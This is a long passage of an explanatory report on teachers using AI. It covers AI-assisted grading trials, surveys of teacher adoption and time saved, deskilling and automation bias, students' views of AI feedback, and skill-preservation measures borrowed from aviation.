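Some graders seem to work well with AI. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested the tool FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students, 11 teaching assistants and 1,366 essays. For each of the two essay assignments, students wrote a draft, got comments from a teaching assistant and revised it. The researchers randomly chose which teaching assistants would have AI suggestions for the first assignment, and the groups swapped for the second.

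The assistants graded with a long list of criteria, such as whether the student explained that both buyers and sellers bear the burden of a tax. For each criterion, FeedbackWriter highlighted the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the criterion, and drafted a comment. The assistant's comment box started out empty, so an assistant who wanted to use the AI's draft had to insert it, and could then edit it.

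Assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements, or nearly three per essay, and kept the rest. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft, Lu and colleagues found that students who got feedback written with AI help scored about 5 percentage points higher on their final drafts than other students. The reported effect of 0.50 SD is probably relative to the variation left over after their adjustments, because 5 points is only about 0.3 of the ordinary SD of the final scores.

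This comparison may have unfairly favored the AI-assisted feedback, because Lu and colleagues scored the drafts with GPT-4o, using the same method that FeedbackWriter used to assess them. If GPT-4o misapplied a criterion, the feedback could lead students into a mistake and the scoring could then give them credit for it. Lu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scoring by having an expert assess 60 essays, and the two agreed on 85% of the criteria. But students who had received the AI-assisted feedback did no better on a later test of the economics, which people graded without knowing which feedback each student had received. The tool seems to have improved the essays, but it is unclear whether students learned more.

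The assistants may have kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements because of automation bias, or because the AI was usually right. The expert's check suggests that it was right about 85% of the time. If so, the assistants probably accepted some errors, though perhaps not many. This comparison is rough, because the expert read only a small sample of essays and the assistants may have reversed some correct judgements. Planting a few known errors among the suggestions would have shown much more clearly how often the assistants caught them.

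Other evidence suggests that the assistants were paying attention. They told the researchers that they formed their own view before looking at the AI's. They reversed more than four of the AI's judgements per essay on the first assignment but fewer than one on the second, probably because the second assignment had clearer criteria and the AI made fewer mistakes. Growing complacency is a less likely explanation, because the groups had swapped and the assistants who used AI on the second assignment hadn't used it on the first.

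The assistants spent about as long on each essay with AI as without it, and they wrote more comments. Because they took just as long and regularly overruled the AI, they were probably still getting most of the practice that grading provides. They did get less practice at putting criticism into words, since about half of their comments began as AI suggestions.

The assistants noticed that the AI tended to be stricter than they were, and several preferred this. They thought it was easier to see that the AI had wrongly criticised a student than to spot a problem it had missed. The Greek teachers let more of a harsh error stand when it came from an AI, but they corrected lenient scores even less well, so the assistants could be right that strictness is the safer fault. The assistants also had an advantage over the Greek teachers, because each of the AI's judgements covered one small point and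 came with the sentences it was based on.

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* describes similar behaviour among schoolteachers near Seattle, who valued the AI's written comments even when they doubted its scores. Those teachers had volunteered to try the system, and the Michigan assistants were chosen competitively and had trained for a semester in giving feedback. Both groups may have been more careful than a tired teacher would be with a tool the school bought to save time.

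### From deference to lost skill

The Greek teachers showed automation bias, not lost skill, since a seven-minute survey can't have eroded skills built over two decades of grading. But deferring to AI could erode those skills if it led teachers to read less. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates the grading load for an instructor with 50 students. If each student writes 1,500 words and gets 200 words of feedback, the instructor reads and writes 85,000 words for a single assignment, nearly the length of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. With that much work, an instructor who has found the AI's scores reasonable for the first 10 essays has an obvious reason to skim the other 40.

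Teachers who skim essays lose practice at reading closely, and they also become less likely to catch the AI's next error. They can object only to scores that look wrong without a close reading, such as a 35 for the best student in the class. AI graders rarely give such scores if they pull everything toward the middle. A 62 looks reasonable for almost any essay, so a teacher who sees one would have little reason to start reading closely again.

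AI grading could also mis-skill new teachers, who learn what excellent and failing work looks like partly by seeing which essays get very high and very low scores. If they learned from an AI that gave 62 to an essay worth 50 and 65 to one worth 77, they might come to think the two essays were about equally good.

FeedbackWriter doesn't show whether using AI weakened the assistants' grading skills. Half of the assistants used AI on the first assignment and graded the second without it, and one of them told the researchers that they were nervous about going back. On the second assignment, this group gave less helpful feedback than the assistants who had AI, but the difference could reflect the lack of the tool rather than a loss of skill. To tell which, the study would have needed assistants who graded the second assignment alone and had never used AI. Several assistants wanted to imitate the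 AI's better comments but said they didn't have time, which suggests that seeing good examples wasn't enough to change how they worked.

Williamson raises the same worry about a whole country's examiners. In England, many practising teachers grade national exams each year and take what they learn back to their own classes. If AI replaced them, schools would lose that source of expertise, and the exam system would have fewer people who could step in when the AI failed. Williamson argues this from principle and doesn't test it. For now, Ofqual's rules don't allow AI alone to grade a student's exam answer.

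A gradual loss of skill could also make AI graders look better than they are. Researchers judge these systems mainly by how closely their scores match people's, so the test depends on how well those people grade. If teachers start from the AI's score and adjust it a little, their scores will be closer to the AI's whether or not the AI is right. The Michigan assistants' scores were more consistent with each other when they used AI. They may have been applying the criteria more carefully, as several of them believed, or the AI may have led them all toward the same scores.

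## What teachers report and how they use AI

How much these risks matter depends on how many teachers use AI and how much of their work they give it. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, but a few studies have looked at what teachers typed into AI tools.

### How many teachers use AI

In the United States, teachers' use of AI rose quickly and then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, by the American research organisation RAND, found that 18% of teachers used AI for teaching in autumn 2023. A later RAND survey found that a quarter of English, maths and science teachers had used it for planning or teaching during the 2023–24 school year. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), which surveyed 2,232 public-school teachers, found that 60% had used it the following school year. Gallup asked about any use for work, so some of this jump may come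 from the broader question.

A newer Gallup survey put the figure at 59% for 2025–26 (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Langreo (2026) likewise reports in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* that educators' use held steady over the past year.

The total share of teachers who use AI can stay flat even when how much each teacher uses it changes, because the total counts someone who asked a chatbot for one quiz the same as someone who plans every lesson with it. In 2024–25, 32% of teachers used AI at least weekly and 28% used it less often.

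Other surveys have found higher figures. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, found 85% of teachers using AI in 2024–25, compared with Gallup's 60% for the same year. According to THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026), a poll of 11,500 educators by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials, found 80%. That figure includes 22% who had tried AI only once or twice, and people who answer a marketplace's poll may like online tools more than most teachers do.

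The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,033 teachers in Britain in June 2026 for Bett, an education technology trade show. Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, reports that about 80% used AI regularly, twice as many as a year before. The reported share of teachers who use AI at all depends a lot on who asks and how, and the share who use it every week is more useful for judging how much practice teachers might lose.

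Many of the teachers who don't use AI have decided against it. In Illinois, 32% of teachers never use it in the classroom, and 44% of this group think AI should not be used in education, according to the University of Illinois' *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI?* If teachers elsewhere hold similar views, the plateau could last for a while. These objections also make deskilling harder to study, because teachers who refuse AI on principle probably plan and grade differently from other teachers.

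### Mostly planning, seldom grading

Gallup's 2025 survey is the most detailed on what teachers use AI for. In it, 37% of teachers used AI at least once a month to prepare lessons, 33% to make worksheets and other activities, and 25% to write tests. Only 16% used it that often to grade or give feedback, and 75% never used it for this.

Other surveys have found a similar pattern. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that in a survey in England in late 2025, 54% of teachers used AI for lesson planning and 39% for school reports, but only 11% used it while teaching. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) describes a US district where 94% of educators used AI in some way, more for planning and messages to parents than for scoring or analysing student work. *The Classroom AI Reality Check* reports that three-quarters of the almost 3,400 teachers surveyed in New South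 Wales in 2026 used AI to develop course materials.

Schools don't seem to be holding teachers back from grading with AI. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports that 58% of the 2,069 teachers Gallup surveyed in early 2026 had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Of those who had guidance, 36% said it encouraged them to grade with AI and only 10% said it discouraged them. So most teachers who grade by hand probably do so by choice or out of habit, and they could change their minds quickly if they had a better tool.

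For now, any loss of grading skill could affect only a minority of teachers. Planning skill is more at risk, though a teacher who gets one worksheet a month from a chatbot still does nearly all the planning.

### How Gallup arrived at 5.9 hours

Gallup's best-known finding is that teachers who used AI at least weekly in 2024–25 saved 5.9 hours a week, or about six working weeks over a school year. The figure comes from teachers' own estimates rather than timed measurements. Gallup asked about six tasks, including making worksheets, grading and paperwork. Teachers who used AI for a task at least monthly said whether it saved them time, and those who said it did estimated the weekly hours saved to the nearest half hour. Gallup trimmed the most extreme answers, subtracted any time lost to AI, and added up the results for the six tasks.

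To report how much time AI saves, a teacher has to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Suppose a teacher used to give the whole class the same worksheet but now has AI write three versions, for students at different levels. Writing all three without AI might have taken two hours longer, so the teacher reports saving two hours. But the teacher wrote only one before, and may be working as long as ever.

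Adding up the tasks can also count the same time twice. Gallup left some tasks out of the total to avoid this, but it kept both making worksheets and modifying materials to meet students' needs, and a worksheet rewritten for weaker readers could count as either.

The estimates from less frequent users look too high. Teachers who used AI monthly estimated that it saved them the equivalent of 2.9 hours a week, or more than 12 hours a month, even though they used it only about once a month for any one task.

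Weekly users are also self-selected, since teachers who found AI useless presumably stopped using it. Averaged over all teachers, the estimated saving was 2.3 hours a week in schools with an AI policy and 1.7 hours in schools without one. The two randomized English trials found savings of less than an hour a week, though only on lesson preparation.

Newer surveys suggest that teachers who use AI are more likely to feel less burdened than to work fewer hours. In the YouGov poll, 51% of the teachers who used AI said it had reduced their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours and 55% worked the same number. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, adds that one in ten said AI had increased their workload. In Gallup's latest survey, 64% of AI users said it freed up time for the work they value most, such as helping students. Utecht (2026), in *Teachers Using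 AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*, notes that most of that 64% gained only "somewhat more time", while 29% of users noticed no effect and 7% lost time.

The effect on expertise depends on how teachers use the hours they save. They get less practice if they replace planning with meetings, but more if they replace paperwork with closer reading of essays. In both cases they would tell YouGov that their hours hadn't changed, so those responses can't show whether they are getting more or less practice.

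### What teachers type

Records of what people type into AI tools don't depend on memory. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations between university educators and its AI model, Claude. More than half were about developing courses and teaching materials, and only about 7% were about assessing students. But in nearly half of the conversations about grading, educators handed most of the task to Claude.

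Together with the surveys, this suggests that educators seldom grade with AI but often delegate a lot when they do. However, the conversations came from university staff who had chosen to use Claude, and don't show what those staff did afterward. A lecturer might ask for a score and then read the essay anyway, or use the AI's score only to check their own.

The Turkish trial provides the best records from schoolteachers, who mostly asked the AI tool for materials such as worksheets. *The Classroom AI Reality Check* reports that only 16% of their conversations were about instructional support, such as correcting misconceptions, adapting work for different students or giving feedback. Teachers seldom sought help with these harder parts of teaching even though the tool had ready-made options for all three and they had an hour of training in how to use it.

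Even enthusiasts seem to want much the same from AI. Stanford SCALE's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool* examined the heaviest users of MagicSchool, a collection of AI tools for teachers. More than half of their ten most-used tools were for supporting classroom activities, including tools for making materials and planning lessons.

### Where teachers draw the line

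In interviews, teachers describe limits that these records can't show. For *Relief or displacement?*, researchers interviewed 22 teachers in a large American school district in spring 2025. Fourteen had taught for more than ten years. The district encouraged AI use and its director of educational technology sent the invitations, so the group may have been friendlier to AI than most teachers.

Many teachers insisted on reviewing what AI produced. A middle-school teacher said using an AI lesson plan without going through it was "not okay". A social studies teacher was happy to start a test or some feedback with AI, but thought teachers should edit it and then "grade the writing" themselves. Another used AI to skip "bureaucratic nonsense" and resented colleagues who assumed this took no thought. The teachers' reasons for these limits included AI's factual errors, such as wrong dates in history,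 and a wish to sound like themselves.

Privacy precautions can also unintentionally keep teachers in practice. One teacher removed names, personal details and drawings from student work before pasting it into a chatbot, and sometimes found it easier to grade the work without it. If the school bought an approved grading tool that accepted whole documents, that teacher would have one less reason to grade without AI.

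*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* examines these limits task by task, using interviews with 13 teachers, four administrators and a student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. The table shows how many of the 13 teachers would accept each level of help.

| Task | No AI | Ideas or checks only | A draft to edit | Substantial or near-final help | Unclear |
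|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Writing quizzes and tests | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Grading quizzes | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback to students | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Setting learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

According to the study, teachers hand work over to AI when they can check the result against an outside standard, such as a textbook or a list of grading criteria. For example, a computer science teacher had AI write a twelve-question exam paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. The teacher kept using AI for exam papers but checked them against the book. A teacher at a private school would let AI grade open-ended work only if the AI had the full grading criteria.

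This doesn't explain every refusal. Quizzes have answer keys, yet only one of the six government-school teachers would let AI do much of the quiz grading, compared with four of the five private-school teachers. Several of the government-school teachers expected students to see AI grading as a shortcut or a sign that the teacher didn't work hard. They did the grading themselves because of how using AI would look, but this also kept them in practice.

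The rule about checking is sensible, but it protects students from bad materials better than it protects teachers from losing skill. It works only while teachers can still judge the result, and that ability could weaken if they stop doing the work themselves. A science teacher with 17 years' experience had this problem with an unfamiliar topic. Two attempts to teach it with AI's help failed, and the lesson worked only once the teacher went back to the textbook. The teacher now reads the textbook first and uses AI after understanding the topic.

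Teachers may also abandon these limits under pressure. A maths teacher with classes of 50 to 70 said government teachers can lose a month of lessons to other duties, such as polio campaigns and elections. This teacher was among the most cautious about AI, but expected colleagues who returned to such a backlog to stop thinking about whether AI's effects were good or bad. The table records only what teachers said they did or would do, because nobody observed them at work.

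### Teachers who feel they have stopped growing

None of the teachers quoted in these two studies describes having lost a skill. An American teacher with more than a decade of experience wondered what the job was for, asking, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?" A social studies teacher in Pakistan predicted that with ready-made answers a person's own effort "becomes zero".

Ahmed's *When AI teaches, what happens to teaching?* comes closest to a first-hand report. It draws on interviews with 23 high-school teachers in the UAE, Egypt, Bahrain, Britain and the United States, all of whom regularly used AI tools. One was the teacher quoted earlier who simply follows the dashboard's suggestions. As AI took over more of the planning, diagnosis and feedback, teachers found they were thinking less deeply about this work. One said, "I don't feel tired anymore — but I don't feel like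 I'm growing either."

That complaint is about no longer growing, which is different from losing skill. Ahmed agrees that the teachers hadn't suddenly lost competence and describes them as gradually feeling less challenged. But people in many jobs stop feeling challenged after some years, with or without AI. Ahmed also doesn't report how many of the 23 felt this way or compare them with teachers who didn't use AI.

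Many of these teachers also said they doubted themselves when they disagreed with the software. Similarly, the Greek teachers deferred to a harsh AI score despite their doubts about AI grading. A teacher who always defers misses the chance to find out whether their own judgment was right.

Some of Ahmed's teachers used the same tools but still did the thinking themselves. One showed students the software's ratings and asked why they thought it had rated them that way. A teacher probably learns more about the students from their answers than from the ratings.

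Few teachers seem to look for AI that would build their own skills. In June 2025, 61 American maths educators spent two days writing criteria for judging AI tools. Demszky, Mah and Higgins (2026) found in *Practitioner Voices Summit* that the educators treated AI as a coach for teachers' professional learning in only 3% of more than 200 criteria, and as an assistant that carries out the teacher's goals in nearly all the rest. Companies that build what teachers ask for will therefore mostly build tools that do teachers' work for them.

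### Trainees and new teachers

New teachers have the most to lose from relying on AI, because it could keep them from learning skills their older colleagues already have. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 69% of teachers with five years' experience or less had used AI, compared with 55% of those with more than 20 years. But in the 2026 survey, use was highest among educators in their forties, at 67%, not among the youngest.

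*AI-TPACK in Action* describes how six trainees planned lessons with AI. In the "AI-led" pattern, trainees passively adopted what the AI produced, while in the "human-led" pattern they had their own purpose and judged the output critically. For example, one trainee might ask for a lesson on photosynthesis and teach whatever comes back. Another, who is still doing the planning, might know that students often think plants get their food from the soil, and ask for three questions that would reveal this mistake.

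The more strategic prompts drew on knowledge of teaching. Trainees who know little about teaching might therefore use AI passively, learn little from planning with it, and so continue to use it passively. Six people are far too few to show whether this happens, but it would be worth checking in a larger group.

Guidance may help trainee teachers use AI better. *Scaffolding AI-Integrated lesson planning* followed 137 trainees who wrote 203 prompts. At first they interacted little with the AI and were weak at combining technology with knowledge of their subject and how to teach it. The researchers then introduced guidance, and 66 trainees in this second phase used AI more thoughtfully.

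The study's summary mentions no comparison group, so the improvement may partly reflect ordinary progress or keener trainees. Trainees could also get better at producing lessons with AI without getting better at planning them alone, and neither study of trainees reports testing this.

Only three of the 22 American interviewees were in their first two years of teaching, and AI didn't always make their work easy. One described rewriting a prompt "over and over" before giving up. Another gave a class some AI-written questions about a video, and a student guessed that AI had written them because they were "weirdly worded". Tools with these flaws leave a new teacher plenty to do, but newer models need less correcting, so teachers who started in 2026 may get less practice from fixing AI's mistakes.

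### Why asking teachers isn't enough

Teachers may not know whether their skills have declined. In the experiments described earlier, people often misjudged how much they had learned with AI, even right after finishing the task. A slow decline over two years should be even harder to notice.

Teachers' ratings of their work have the same problem. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 57% of teachers who used AI for grading and feedback said it improved the quality of that work. They may be right, but they were rating work they had done with AI's help. A teacher whose judgement had weakened might be more impressed by the AI's comments, because the teacher would notice fewer of its mistakes.

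Interviews also can't distinguish teachers who have lost skill from those who only fear they have. Suppose three teachers have used AI to plan lessons for two years. The first has become worse at planning and says so. The second plans as well as ever but has read about deskilling and worries that it is happening. The third has become worse and hasn't noticed. An interviewer would hear the same complaint from the first two and nothing from the third.

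Embarrassment may also affect what teachers say. Students had called one teacher in the American interviews a cheat for using ChatGPT, and another teacher expected some parents to be very upset if they found out. Teachers who expect that reaction have a reason to stress how carefully they check everything. The Turkish teachers' short conversations give some reason to doubt that teachers always check so carefully.

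Surveys of teachers have mostly asked about AI's effects on students. *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (Gaines, 2026) reports a poll in which most teachers worried that AI was making it harder for students to learn to think for themselves, while many used it to save time. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 57% of teachers expected weekly AI use to reduce students' independent thinking. The Gallup report gives no such figure for teachers' own thinking, so the lack of complaints about it may only mean that they weren't asked.

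A survey could ask teachers to predict how well they would grade ten essays without AI, then have them grade the essays. If heavy AI users overestimated themselves more than other teachers did, that would suggest they had lost skill without noticing. Showing that AI caused the loss would still require testing the same teachers repeatedly.

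## What students gain or lose in contact with their teachers

Teachers who let AI read their students' work can lose touch with those students, even if they still grade as well as ever. From an essay, a teacher might learn that a student mistakes coincidences for causes, or stopped trying in October. Students who know their teacher will read an essay also have someone to write it for, which may make them work harder and take the comments more seriously.

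Researchers can test both ideas. If teachers learn about students by reading their work, those who delegate grading should know less about what their students misunderstand. If students care who reads their work, they should behave differently when they think the reader is a machine. Nearly all the evidence is about how students respond.

### The same feedback under two labels

A teacher's comments may differ in quality from a chatbot's, so comparing the two doesn't show whether students care who wrote them. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, describe a study by Er and colleagues in which programming students improved their work more after an instructor's feedback than after GPT-4's. The students didn't know which they had received, so the instructor's comments were probably just more useful.

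Vu and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same person play both parts. They told 27 computer science students to expect one text-chat session with a human tutor and one with an AI tutor, but a human wrote all the messages. The students felt equally competent after both sessions, and 13 of them remarked on how similar the tutors' feedback was. But when they rated how well they got on with the tutor and how much they felt the tutor cared about them, the median score was 19 out of 24 for the "human" and 16 for the "AI". This gap wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making four comparisons. In interviews, though, students often doubted that an AI could really care about them.

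Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, looked at how long 148 adults worked on an online coding tutorial in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback. Some got the feedback after five seconds and knew it came from an AI. The others waited a minute, and the researchers told about half of them that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from a human teaching assistant.

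People who believed their feedback came from a teaching assistant worked 28% longer on each part of the tutorial than those who had waited for AI feedback. But 23 of the 50 people in the teaching-assistant group didn't believe this. They worked less and wrote simpler programs than the people who knew they were getting AI feedback. About a quarter of them admitted skimming the comments, compared with a tenth or less of everyone else.

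The 28% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out people who doubted that a person had helped them. Morris and Maes asked about this belief at the end, and people who had enjoyed the tutorial may have been more willing to believe it. If the doubters are included, the results from the two halves of the group roughly cancel out, and the human label made almost no difference to how long people worked on average.

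Older research also suggests that labeling feedback as human or computer-generated affects students' feelings more than their results. Vu and colleagues cite a study by Lipnevich and Smith in which essays improved about equally whether students thought the comments came from an instructor or a computer. In a follow-up, some students ignored the computer's praise because they assumed it praised everybody. Morris and Maes cite a review of 41 studies that found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback, though the results varied a lot.

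*LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) found that learners trusted an AI system's feedback about as much as educators' feedback and were more satisfied with the AI feedback.

### What students think of AI grades

Students may mind AI more when it decides their grade. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining the grader to students improves their view of it. At a large American university, 155 students wrote short explanations of computer code, which GPT-4 graded. The researchers told 81 of them how the grader worked and how accurate it had been. The other 74 knew only that it was an AI.

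The students who got the explanation rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on average, on a scale from −2 to +2, compared with 0.59 for the others. They were no more willing to let it grade their exams, though both groups mildly favoured this (0.78 and 0.84). The students were about evenly split between waiting a week for a person's feedback and getting the AI's immediately.

These students were already used to automatic grading, and they could appeal to the course staff if they thought a grade was wrong. A two-line explanation of code also reveals little about the student who wrote it. Students might feel differently if a machine graded a personal essay, such as one about a grandmother's funeral.

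In *SlideItRight* (2025), 82% of students considered human feedback reliable, compared with 50% for AI feedback. But 88% thought the AI feedback gave them something they could act on, compared with 68% for the human feedback. Students don't always trust human graders either. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students rated a writing instructor's comments highest, but some in an operating systems course complained of unfair grading and wanted their human graders to be more consistent.

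The best account of AI grading in schools comes from the pilot near Seattle, where 19 teachers tried it on 936 pieces of student work. According to *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, some students in an English class were confused when the AI praised their work but gave it a low score, and they asked their teacher whether the grade was accurate and what it meant. The AI's inconsistency led to a conversation that might not otherwise have happened, though a shy student with the same low score might say nothing.

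When a science teacher in the pilot suggested leaving all the grading to the AI, every student objected. "They want to know I'm reading their work," the teacher explained, adding that the students hoped a person would notice their jokes and feelings. The teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than their own, and the students were happy to use it to check their work before handing it in, so they weren't objecting to its quality.

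Another teacher in the pilot asked the AI to rewrite its feedback as one paragraph "in teacher voice". This may make the comments easier to follow, but it is risky if students think the teacher wrote them and later find out otherwise. The doubters in Morris and Maes's experiment did worse than people who knew they were getting AI feedback. Students who know their teacher would probably be less suspicious at first, but they also know how that teacher normally writes and might notice the difference.

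All of this comes from the teachers, because the researchers didn't interview any students.

### Do students feel less connected?

The Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed 1,030 American high-school students and 806 teachers in the summer of 2025 (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025, *Hand in Hand*). Half of the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher, and 49% agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class isn't really doing the job.

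Among students who reported many uses of AI in their classes, 56% felt less connected to their teachers, compared with 46% of those who reported few or none. This difference is probably too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that AI caused the feeling. Students who dislike AI may notice it more. Nearly half of the students who reported little or no AI also said they felt less connected, so some of them must have been expressing a general opinion rather than describing their own experience.

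The question also covered every use of AI in class, including students working with chatbots while the teacher stood nearby. Its answers therefore can't show how students feel about a teacher who approves AI scores at home. The fall in motivation among the Turkish students can't show this either, because their teachers mostly used AI to make materials.

In the same survey, 38% of students said they would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they didn't understand something. Several of the computer science students in Vu and colleagues' experiment felt pressure not to make mistakes or ask too many questions when working with the "human" tutor. In the Seattle pilot, an English teacher noticed that some struggling students became more confident when they could get the AI's comments before showing their work to anyone. A private first attempt could make it easier for a student who is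 afraid of looking stupid to approach the teacher later, but it could also mean that the teacher never finds out how much trouble the student had.

### Do teachers know their students less well?

Nobody seems to have tested whether teachers who delegate grading know less about their students, or whether they can still name the misconceptions in their class. Lu and colleagues, who gave teaching assistants AI-drafted comments, list trust, accountability and the relationship between assistants and students among their questions for future research.

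The little evidence that exists points the other way. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the Seattle pilot, which involved 21 teachers and more than 600 students. The software summarised students' conversations with AI and listed their most common questions and misconceptions. Teachers rated these summaries among the most helpful features for understanding what students needed, and used them to decide what to reteach.

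This is plausible, since a summary can reveal a pattern that a tired teacher misses by the twenty-fifth essay. But the evidence is the teachers' own reports about a product, and some of the researchers work for its developer. Nobody checked whether the teachers knew more about their students than they would have if they had read the work themselves. A list of misconceptions about *Macbeth* would also probably leave out something personal, such as a student's unexpected paragraph about a father who left.

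The grading trial suggested earlier, in which only half the teachers read their students' essays, could test this if all the teachers also predicted each student's mistakes on a quiz and named the students who had lost interest in the subject. The predictions should be about individuals, because a teacher could learn the class's most common mistakes from a summary without knowing who makes them.

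How much contact students gain or lose when teachers grade with AI probably depends on the school. A primary teacher spends all day with the same thirty children and has many ways to get to know them besides grading their work. A secondary teacher may see 150 students for a few hours a week each, and know the quiet ones mainly through their writing. In a large university course, a teaching assistant may never have met the student, so there is little contact to lose.

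### Does the saved time go to students?

AI could also give teachers more contact with students, if teachers spend the time it saves with them. Suppose grading thirty essays takes a teacher five hours and AI cuts this to one. If the teacher spent two of the four saved hours talking to students about their essays, each student would get four minutes. Many students would learn more from that conversation than from a written comment, provided the teacher knew what was in the essay.

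Teachers do much of their grading in the evening or at the weekend, and saving that time doesn't free up any of the school day. Teachers may be better rested and more patient, which is good for students too, but a school that wants more conversations between teachers and students has to make room for them in the timetable.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how teachers use the time AI saves. Vilcarino and Langreo (2025), in *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students*, report that 55% of the teachers surveyed by the Center for Democracy & Technology said AI had given them more time to interact directly with students. But 71% said students' use of AI had created extra work because teachers had to check whether students had done their own assignments. Teachers may therefore spend some of the time AI saves checking for cheating, which is unlikely to bring them closer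 to their students.

The survey didn't measure teachers' time directly. To find out whether students really get more attention, researchers would have to record how teachers spend their days before and after they start using AI.

### Drafts that led to more comments

One experiment shows that AI can increase the feedback students get even if it doesn't save time. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, studied a machine-learning course at an American university with 11 teaching assistants and 88 participating students. The teaching assistants had to grade every homework answer, but written comments were optional and had been rare in the past.

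Assistants first graded each answer alone. For a random half of the answers, they then saw an AI-drafted comment, which they could send, edit or ignore. Over 2,828 answers, assistants commented on 32.5% of those with a draft and 21.7% of those without one, a difference of 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 13.0).

| Homework | Answers with a comment, no AI draft | Answers with a comment, AI draft |
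|---|---|---|
| First | 39.8% | 50.2% |
| Second | 17.7% | 25.1% |
| Third | 23.9% | 35.9% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 20.5% |

The comments were also longer, averaging about 200 characters with a draft and 115 without. The assistants took about as long per character either way, so they probably spent more time on comments in total. The drafts seem to have helped by making it easier to start. Several assistants said they often knew what was wrong with an answer but not how to word it.

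Students rated the comments almost equally useful whether or not the assistant had seen an AI draft (3.48 and 3.47 out of 5). In interviews, nine students generally couldn't tell which comments AI had helped write, and all nine wanted a person to stay involved.

This is good evidence that AI can lead to more feedback on students' mistakes, but weaker evidence that it brings teachers and students closer. The AI received only the question, the model solution, the grading criteria and the student's answer. Each assistant graded everyone's answer to one question, so never saw a student's whole homework.

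The assistants also put in less effort over time, and by the fourth homework they commented on only a fifth of the answers even when they had a draft. One assistant suggested that they would need some incentive to keep going.

### Lost contact and lost skill

When a teacher approves scores without reading the essays, the loss of contact is more certain than any loss of skill, because it doesn't depend on a theory about how skills decay. It is less clear how much the lost contact harms students. Many students want a person to read their work, but the experiments don't show that they learn more just because they believe someone has.

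Teachers can lose their skill at grading without losing their knowledge of their students, and the reverse can also happen. Practising on anonymous essays from another school will keep a teacher good at grading but teach them nothing about their own students. A teacher who talks to every student but never grades may know them very well and still forget what separates a B from a C. A school that tested only how well its teachers grade without AI could miss that they knew less and less about their students.

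Contact should also be easier to restore, since a teacher can start reading again with the next set of essays. But a student who stopped trying in October may have failed the course by then. Reading will also help less if the teacher's skill has weakened, because a teacher who can no longer see why an argument fails won't learn much about how the student thinks.

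## Measures meant to preserve skill and how well they work

Schools that use AI can try to protect teachers' skill by keeping some work free of AI, teaching people to check AI's output, or training new teachers differently. Governments can also require a person to review what AI produces. These measures change what people do, whereas hint-giving tools and limits on AI's accuracy change the AI itself.

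Regular practice keeps skills from fading. Warnings and lessons about AI help people catch its errors even if their skills have already weakened.

### Flying by hand

Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer than schools. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, notes that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. It encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally hand-fly whole departures and arrivals, and possibly entire flights, when conditions are suitable. This takes little extra time because the flights are happening anyway. The guidance also recommends including surprises in training, because pilots may know the standard exercises too well for their performance to show their underlying skill.

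None of this is binding. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, is more cautious about hand-flying with passengers on board. It reports that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain height.

Some evidence suggests that practice helps preserve skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. But the study compared existing groups and didn't test whether giving pilots extra practice improved their flying. It also measured fine control of the aircraft, not thinking skills.

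Many doctors want similar protection. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries and found that 84% saw a need for training sessions without AI and 70% supported formal rules, such as a minimum number of procedures done without it. These are opinions about a risk few of them can have seen, because AI is still rare in their field. Marchi and Corbetta also cite an FAA requirement for minimum hours of manual flying as a precedent, but the FAA guidance advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

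### Grading a few essays blind

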